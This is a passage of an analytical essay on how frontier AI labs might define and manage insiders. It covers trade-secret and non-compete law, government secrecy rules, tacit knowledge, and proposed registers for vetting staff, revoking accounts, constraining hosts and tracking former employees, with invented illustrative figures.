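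PepsiCo argued that Redmond knew its pricing and marketing plans for 1995, including "attack plans" for particular markets, and could not help relying on them at Quaker. It did not claim that Quaker had stolen a formula or a list of distributors. The Seventh Circuit agreed with PepsiCo, in an opinion that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full. Judge Flaum compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the opposing team "playbook in hand". Under this theory, which lawyers call inevitable disclosure, an employer can win by showing that a former employee's new job will inevitably lead them to rely on its secrets, whether or not they mean to.

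Flaum distinguished Redmond's knowledge of particular plans from the general skills he had acquired at PepsiCo, which he was free to use. Taking a similar job at a competitor was not enough by itself, as the same court had held in 1987.

Redmond's honesty also mattered. On the day he accepted Quaker's offer, he told PepsiCo's head of human resources that he had not yet accepted one. The trial judge concluded that nobody could trust Redmond when the only practical check was his own word. Flaum conceded that Redmond might only have wanted leverage in negotiations, but he deferred to the judge who had heard the witnesses.

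The order barred Redmond from the job through May 1995 and from ever using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The job ban's length did not closely match how long his knowledge would stay useful, because PepsiCo's annual plan covered all of 1995 and its strategic plan covered three years. A longer ban would have protected more of PepsiCo's plans but harmed his career more. Flaum noted that the case against the order would have been stronger if the job ban had been permanent.

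The best argument for the doctrine is that an employer can rarely observe someone using a remembered secret, so by the time there is proof, the harm is done. But the doctrine can also give an employer the benefit of a non-compete agreement that the employee never signed and was never paid for. It is also hard to predict how courts will apply it. The trial judge in Redmond's case lifted an emergency order after two days because PepsiCo's fears seemed speculative, then granted a longer one within a month.

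### Federal limits and California's refusal

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, a federal judge may issue an order against "threatened misappropriation" but may not prevent anyone from taking a job. Any conditions the order places on the job must rest on evidence of such a threat and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with state laws that protect people's freedom to work.

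Under the Act, therefore, a court cannot restrict a former employee merely because of what they know. A judge could probably keep the researcher off a particular project if the researcher had offered to reproduce the lab's methods there, but not just because the researcher remembered them. The Act leaves state remedies in place, though, so an employer in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure can still seek an order like PepsiCo's under that state's law.

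California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine. A state appeals court rejected it in 2002 in *Schlage Lock Company v. Whyte*. An earlier California decision had endorsed the doctrine, but the state's supreme court removed that decision from the published reports, which left no binding precedent until *Schlage*, according to the law firm Proskauer. California also voids most non-compete agreements with employees. A lab there can enforce a promise of secrecy, but it generally can't make a researcher wait before joining a rival.

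### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI's suit against OpenAI tested how far these rules let one AI lab recruit from another. xAI claimed that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case on February 24, 2026. As North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports, she found no allegation that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets once they worked there. She gave xAI until March 17 to try again.

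The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, whom xAI has sued separately over files, and on a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and wanted the techniques behind xAI's Grok 4. The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that Lin worried about making employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". OpenAI says that Li never worked for it.

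Lin dismissed the case permanently on June 15. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any of its secrets in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that, at most, the complaint described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the federal Act does not prohibit.

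This was the latest ruling in the case, and xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13 (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs. To win them, OpenAI has to show that xAI brought its claim in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI was wrong.

Lin's approach follows earlier cases. Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted*, a legal analysis of the February ruling, explains that federal courts in the Ninth Circuit require specific facts about use and do not infer it just because someone moved to a competitor and took up similar work. This requirement protects ordinary job changes, but a former employer may have no way to get those facts before a court lets the case proceed.

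Proof could be difficult even with access to a rival's records. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how a company could show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped anything inside a frontier model. The use of a remembered method is probably harder to prove, because there may be no copied file to look for. If the departed researcher suggests an idea at a meeting, even the new employer may not know whether it came from the old lab or from general experience.

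In its suit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, Apple alleges much more direct conduct. Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple employee, told Apple employees interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. The claim is unproven, but it describes the kind of inducement that Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. According to Apple's complaint, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, though that number alone would prove little under the rule in xAI's case.

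### Paid waiting periods at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has reportedly dealt with the problem by routinely enforcing non-compete clauses of up to 12 months, usually while continuing to pay a salary. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) attributes this to former employees who spoke to Business Insider. The length of the clause depends partly on seniority. Their accounts are not a published policy, so it is unclear how many people the longest clauses cover.

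A paid waiting period has advantages over a permanent label. The employee agrees to it, both sides know when it ends, and the employer has to pay for it, which discourages employers from using it on people who know little. It works well for specific secrets, since a year-old training method is often less valuable. It doesn't keep the lab's defenses secret, because a person on paid leave can describe the alarms to someone else on the first day. The researcher also loses a year of practice in a field that moves quickly.

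The waiting periods have not stopped people from joining competitors. Nolan reports an analysis by the British company Zeki Data of researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. If DeepMind treated everyone who joined a rival as a permanent insider, the three companies would employ a growing share of its insiders.

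Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, may restrict non-compete clauses. The government published a working paper on November 26, 2025, partly to find out whether the clauses limit mobility, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Working Paper* (2025). By August 2026 it was still considering time limits, salary thresholds and an outright ban. Most employers surveyed by the law firm Mishcon de Reya supported some reform, but 86% opposed a ban (*Non-compete reform*, 2026). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission gave up trying to impose a general ban in September 2025, though it promised to keep acting against particular agreements (Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*).

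### Governments and their former secret-holders

Governments place tighter restrictions on people who have known state secrets, and their rules explicitly cover former staff. Americans with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. Some intelligence staff also promise to let their agency review what they write before it is published. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that he still had a duty to submit the book after leaving the agency, and that he had breached a duty of trust by not doing so. He had to hand over his profits, even though the government did not argue at that stage that the book contained classified material.

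A separate US law restricts where former intelligence staff can work. People who held certain sensitive posts may not do national security work for a foreign government, or for companies it controls, for 30 months after leaving. For a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, the ban is permanent. Agencies choose which posts to cover based on how much access each gives to sensitive sources and methods. The restriction therefore depends on the access a person used to have, and it probably doesn't apply to a cook at the same agency.

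The Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, passed in 2024, requires many former Australian defense staff to get permission before working for a foreign military or government. The government can exempt some groups of former staff and some countries, including close allies such as the United States and Britain, which are already exempt. The law also covers other Australians who train foreign forces in military tactics or certain controlled technology, even if they never worked in defense.

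China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, places people who leave secret posts under a management period that restricts their employment and foreign travel. Its length depends on how sensitive the post was, and is commonly three to five years for the most sensitive. The duty of secrecy continues indefinitely after the period ends.

The table applies some of these rules, as if each covered the departed researcher, to the researcher's position six months after leaving.

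| Rule | What it restricts | How long it lasts | Still in force after six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's definition of an insider | Nothing by itself | No limit | Yes |
| The order against Redmond | Taking the new job | Through May 1995, about six and a half months after he resigned | Yes, for a few more weeks |
| DeepMind's reported non-competes | Joining a rival | Up to 12 months | Yes, for people with the longest clauses |
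| Review of CIA officers' writing | Publishing without approval | Life | Yes |
| US limit on foreign intelligence work | Security work for foreign governments | 30 months, or permanent for some countries | Yes |
| China's management period | Certain jobs and foreign travel | Depends on the post | Yes, for the most sensitive posts |

The definition of an insider has no end date and restricts nothing. Each of the other rules names an act that the person must avoid or get permission for, and someone can enforce it. A lab could copy parts of these schemes in its contracts, such as a lifelong promise of secrecy and a shorter duty to report a new job. It should be more cautious about copying the review of publications, because its reviewers would work for the company that a critical article might embarrass, while a government agency's reviewers have some duty to the public.

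### Whether know-how travels with one person

All these rules assume that someone who leaves can carry valuable knowledge to a new employer. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, give reasons to think some of it stays behind. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed people who had worked at nuclear weapons laboratories and concluded that designers relied heavily on judgment learned by working beside experienced colleagues. If design and testing stopped for long enough, that judgment could die out, and a country would have to partly reinvent the bomb even if it still had the documents.

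The history of the first atomic bombs gives their argument some support. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb, but the first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and had several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but it did not test one until October 1952. Both countries also had to produce plutonium and build factories, so the delays can't be attributed to missing know-how alone.

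If AI research works the same way, a researcher who moves alone takes less knowledge than the old lab fears. Training a frontier model involves many specialists, and one specialist may not know why a colleague's part of the system works. On this view, the lab should worry more about a team that leaves together, because its members can fill in what the others have forgotten.

Nolan reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, and that two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. In August, four senior Google researchers left to start a company together. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, said an unusually large number of people were leaving to set up companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

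The comparison with nuclear weapons also has weaknesses. The British team had to build an industry, whereas a rival AI lab already has the computers and hundreds of people with similar experience. A hint that a certain method works may be enough for these people, since they can work out the details by experiment, and AI experiments are much cheaper than nuclear tests. One researcher's knowledge would probably help a close competitor a good deal but be of little use to an organization starting from nothing. An access-based definition would miss this difference, because the researcher knows the same things in both cases.

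### The case against a permanent label

Critics of the knowledge clause can object to calling former researchers insiders forever, even if they accept that those researchers know valuable things. A lab cannot vet, monitor or cut off someone who left years ago, yet its list of former insiders keeps growing. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers and replaces 10% of them every year. After ten years it has as many former insiders as current researchers, and most of what the earliest leavers know about its defenses is no longer true.

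Other people could find harmful uses for a list of former insiders, even if nobody can act on it as intended. Nuclear plant operators tell each other whom they have refused access. If AI labs shared their lists in the same way, researchers could find it harder to get jobs because of a label unrelated to their conduct. Those who move between labs, which is common in this field, would look worst.

Science can suffer as well. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind's stricter review made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. Nolan describes friction with researchers who had joined to do open-ended research. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Rivals were also offering a great deal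 of money, but Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed, so a lab that tries to guard its knowledge for life may lose more of the people who have it.

Whistleblowers have the most to lose from the insider label, because a lab could use it to present a warning as a security breach. A former researcher who thinks a model is dangerous is worth hearing because they have inside knowledge. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it by putting their vested shares at risk. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But developing a dangerous model may be legal, so the Act might not protect a researcher with a serious warning.

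Defenders of the clause can reply that a person's knowledge matters even when the lab cannot control the person. If burglars go straight to the one door with a broken alarm, investigators should ask who knew about it, including people who have left. A security team that looks only at current logins might overlook those people. CISA and NPSA may also want their definitions to give organizations a useful reminder that the risk doesn't end when someone leaves.

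The lab can follow that advice without keeping a permanent list of people. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A lab can likewise assume, when planning its defenses, that an attacker has talked to a former employee. When a researcher leaves, the security team can change any procedures the researcher knew that would help an intruder. For training methods, a secrecy agreement that names the protected subjects is more useful than the insider label, and the lab can release the researcher from secrecy on each subject when it publishes the work.

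## Candidate boundaries tested on a frontier AI lab

A lab that wants one rule for deciding who is an insider has five main candidates:

- Employees only: everyone on the lab's payroll.
- Authorized now: everyone who has permission to reach a particular asset, whoever employs them.
- Able now: everyone who can reach the asset, with or without permission.
- Ever authorized: everyone who has permission to reach the asset or used to have it.
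- Any access or knowledge: everyone who has, or once had, access to the lab's resources or knowledge of them.

NIST's definition is close to "authorized now", CERT's to "ever authorized" and CISA's to "any access or knowledge". Those definitions cover all of an organization's resources together, but a lab can also draw a boundary around a single asset, such as its model weights.

### Five boundaries around the weights

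The lab in this table is an invented illustration, and its figures are not estimates for any real company.

| Group | People | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 | 100 have permission |
| Contractors | 1,000 | 10 have permission |
| Recent leavers | 500 | 60 once had permission, and 5 of those still have working credentials |
| Cloud host's staff | 2,000 | Can reach the machines, without permission to read the weights |
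| Outside evaluators | 30 | Can only send the model queries |

Suppose the lab has withdrawn permission from everyone who left, and anyone who can reach the host's machines might be able to get the weights from them. Then up to 2,115 people can reach the weights: the 110 with permission, the 5 people who left but still have working credentials, and the host's 2,000 staff. The next table compares each boundary with these 2,115 people.

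| Boundary | People inside it | Outside it, but able to reach the weights | Inside it, but unable to reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 3,000 | 2,015 | 2,900 |
| Authorized now | 110 | 2,005 | 0 |
| Able now | 2,115 | 0 | 0 |
| Ever authorized | 170 | 2,000 | 55 |
| Any access or knowledge | 4,530 | 2,000 | 4,415 |
| Any access or knowledge, if the host's machines count as lab resources | 6,530 | 0 | 4,415 |

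"Employees only" works poorly as a boundary because it includes 2,900 recruiters, lawyers and others who cannot open the files and excludes ten contractors who can.

Under "authorized now", the list of insiders is short enough for a security team to know everyone on it. The lab gave each of these people permission and can take it away, so the list is sensible to use for vetting and monitoring. But it omits the five people who have left and everyone at the host.

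"Able now" scores perfectly only because it is the standard the test uses to score the other boundaries. In practice, the lab could not list everyone this boundary covers. It would discover the five leavers only through an audit, and only the host knows the names of its 2,000 staff, who make up about 95% of the total. The boundary also treats an engineer who can copy the files from a desk the same as a technician who would have to attack a running server. A graded ranking would record that difference.

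The "ever authorized" boundary adds 60 people who have left the lab, but only 5 of them still have a way in. Some of the other 55 may remember how the lab protects the files.

The "any access or knowledge" boundary includes 4,415 people who cannot reach the weights, and its total changes by 2,000 depending on whether a rented machine counts as one of the lab's resources. Even 6,530 is too low, because CISA's wording has no time limit and the count for the invented lab includes only people who left recently. A real lab may also have many more outside workers. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, have 50,000 people.

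### RAND's advice on reducing access

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report on protecting model weights. At Security Level 2, RAND would let the whole relevant development team have access, while the security team tracks who has access to what and frequently removes unneeded permissions. RAND calls it critical to reduce the number of people with authorized access at Level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders.

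Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab aggressively cuts the number of people with access to them, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter commentary, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly Level 3. If that is right, they should already have reduced access, but none seems to have published how many people can read its weights. Guesses during the dispute over Anthropic's policy ranged from 50 to 3,000.

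The nearest official figure is 200, the minimum number of employees to whom Anthropic must show its unredacted risk reports. Anthropic set this minimum in July 2026 to replace a duty to show the reports to all regular-clearance staff, partly because the company was growing. Since it is a minimum number of readers, it is no basis for estimating how many people have access to the weights.

In the invented lab, cutting authorized access from 110 people to 30 would shrink "authorized now" by nearly three-quarters, but "able now" would fall by only about 4%, from 2,115 to 2,035. The cut would still be worthwhile, because the 80 people who lost access could have copied the weights much more easily than most of the host's staff could. A lab that announced only the fall from 110 to 30 would mislead customers about how many people could still reach the weights.

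Cutting access also reduces productivity if researchers need the weights for their work. RAND suggests limiting that loss with restricted interfaces, since most uses of the weights do not require reading the full files. An engineer can run or adjust a model through software that makes copying it difficult. If 90 of the 110 people worked this way, they could keep doing their jobs and only the other 20 could copy the files directly. At higher security levels, RAND adds hardware limits on how quickly data can leave the system, which would also slow copying by those 20.

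### Work on the highest security level

RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) describes a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged this level impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first draft of requirements for it by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, members of a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

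The draft gives every position in a lab one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. An outside developer's staff get levels from the same scale. The top level is for custodians of the weights, and its rules are strict:

- Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.
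- Everyone else needs a custodian as an escort, including vendors and people at the second-highest level, and the lab logs what they do.
- Any operation on the weights that requires two people's approval must involve at least one custodian.

At the invented lab, these rules would remove unescorted access from nearly all of the host's 2,000 staff. They would also set a minimum number of custodians. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. A lab with three sites would need 27. If all of them counted toward a limit in the low tens on people with access to the weights, few researchers could have access.

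Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against hostile states. A later revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, gives labs two options: government investigators, which would provide the strongest assurance but might require new legal powers, or the five-level scheme by itself. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security among the needs a national program should address.

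The draft's summary of what people must sign includes restrictions after employment only at the top level. That is reasonable for the weights, since a former employee without working credentials can no longer copy them. It may be too little for a researcher who never handled the weights but knows how the lab trains its models.

### Secrets, training data and unreleased models

The best boundary changes when the lab is protecting something else. The numbers in these examples are invented too.

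Suppose 300 staff and 10 contractors have permission to work with an unpublished training method. Another 40 people worked with it before they left, and 25 staff in other teams have learned it through conversation. "Authorized now" covers 310 people and misses 65 who could explain the method to a rival. "Ever authorized" covers 350 and still misses the 25. "Any access or knowledge", applied only to this method, covers all 375 and is the best fit. The knowledge clause adds almost nothing for weights, but here it covers people who would not appear in any access record.

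RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 specialists, rated former employees as a feasible route to a lab's methods for attackers of every ability, even amateurs. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, so a recorder in a conference room is also dangerous, whatever files the person who planted it is allowed to read. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information.

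Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets into compartments, each with its own list of authorized people and nondisclosure agreement. Nobody could work in more than one of the top-level compartments. They acknowledge that this would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some methods give a lab an advantage for weeks and others for years, so a list of people who know a method should have a review date.

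Training data needs a different list of insiders. RAND points out that labs often collect this data from public sources or buy it, so they have less exclusive control over it than over weights. For the sample answers that contractors write, tampering may be a greater danger than theft. Suppose 800 contractors and 50 staff write these answers, and another 200 people who recently left used to write them. "Employees only" would include 2,950 staff who write no answers and exclude 1,000 people who write them or used to. "Authorized now" would exclude the 200 who left, although their answers remain in the training set after their accounts close. "Ever authorized" would cover all 1,050 current and former writers. It is the most useful boundary, because a lab that finds a run of bad answers has to trace who wrote them.

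A lab should also check the data itself. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in isolation until it passes screening, whoever supplied it. They concede that current screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, so the lab would still need its record of contributors.

For the use of an unreleased model, "authorized now" works well. If 1,500 staff, 200 contractors and the 30 evaluators have permission to send queries, the list has 1,730 names. A boundary based on access to the weights would miss every evaluator. "Ever authorized" would add people who can no longer send a query, though they may remember what the model can do. OpenAI described a similar division in October 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI said that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft,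 and that third parties used its most capable models through an online interface.

The "authorized now" boundary works only if the lab closes accounts on time and nobody shares a login. In the Mythos incident, a list of authorized people could have included the contractor's employee but not the other forum members. "Able now" would cover the others in principle, but Anthropic could not have listed people it had never heard of. A lab has to find such users by monitoring the activity on each account.

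### Four registers in place of one label

Since no single boundary suits all four assets, a lab could keep separate registers, each tied to something it can do:

- People to vet: anyone with permission to read the weights or change the systems that protect them, and anyone who can order someone else to do so.
- Accounts to revoke: every login, key and shared password, with its owner and an end date.
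- Hosts to constrain technically: every outside site that holds the weights, with the encryption, chip protections and physical controls required there.
- Leavers with continuing duties: former staff and contractors who know particular secrets, with the subjects they must keep confidential.

The table assigns the eight test people to these registers.

| Test person | Register | What the lab does |
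|---|---|---|
| Staff engineer | Vetting, accounts | Repeats background checks and logs access to the weights |
| Vendor's tester | Vetting if the login reaches sensitive systems; accounts | Has the vendor run any checks, but controls the login itself |
| Engineer who resigned yesterday | Accounts, leavers | Closes every account and confirms in writing that permission has ended |
| Researcher who left six months ago | Leavers | Enforces a secrecy agreement on named subjects |
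| Outsourced data worker | Accounts | Records who wrote which answers |
| Cloud host's technician | Hosts | Requires encryption and a second person at any running server |
| Chip maker's support engineer | Accounts | Issues a login that expires when the repair is due to end |
| Outside safety evaluator | Accounts | Issues a personal login and limits who may read its logs |

At the invented lab, the vetting register would start with the 110 people authorized for the weights. The accounts register could show that the five leavers still have working credentials, without anyone having to decide whether they are insiders. If the lab rents space in three data centers, the hosts register would have three entries instead of 2,000 names. The leavers register would have 60 to 100 names, depending on how many of the people once authorized for the weights also knew the secret training method.

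Registers also help a lab write a clearer security commitment. The lab can state whether it protects the weights against its host's staff. If it instead promised protection against everyone except "insiders", a broader definition of that word would weaken the promise.

A critic could object that one broad label is simpler and that a small lab will not maintain four lists properly. Such a lab could keep one list with a column for each action. The list would still need to include accounts and sites as well as people, since a forgotten key may have no obvious owner.

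### What the registers cost

The registers need continual updating. Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating background checks every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. For 3,000 staff, that is at least 2,000 checks a year. Checking only the 110 people with access to the weights would reduce this to about 100, but the lab would know much less about everyone else. One resignation can change three registers, so the personnel system should update them all at once.

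The registers can also miss some risks. Suppose an engineer leaves the lab and takes a job with its cloud host. The leavers register lists the engineer, and the hosts register lists the data center where the engineer now works, but neither shows that someone who knows the lab's defenses can now reach its machines. The lab could require the host, and perhaps other partners, to disclose such assignments. Investors may not appear in any register, though they can press a company to share its technology. At Level 4, RAND recommends vetting investors and others in positions of influence.

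One official could look for such gaps by comparing all the registers, but a spy could use a combined file to learn whom to approach and perhaps what worries them. RAND notes that foreign agents can hide whom they work for and pose as supporters of a cause the employee believes in. The disclosure form proposed by Thiergart and colleagues follows the one the US government uses for security clearances. In 2015 the government announced that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A lab should therefore keep vetting files apart from the other registers and let the official who compares the registers see only names and types of access.

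Privacy law limits what personal data a lab can collect and how long it can keep that data. In the United States, an employer that buys a background report on someone generally needs the person's written permission, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of the report. California gives employees and contractors the right to see much of the personal information that large companies hold about them. European law requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need, so a lab with staff in Europe would struggle to justify a permanent register of everyone who has left.

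Employment law also restricts how a lab uses the answers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A lab that refused access because of foreign ties would exclude many of its best candidates and could break laws against discrimination by national origin or citizenship. Even a neutral rule can burden some employees more than others. The draft Level 5 standard requires people from the middle level upward to report foreign contacts, which is a small burden for some but a constant one for those whose parents live abroad. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* favors vetting based on the risk of the particular job, which is easier when few of a lab's jobs give access to the weights.
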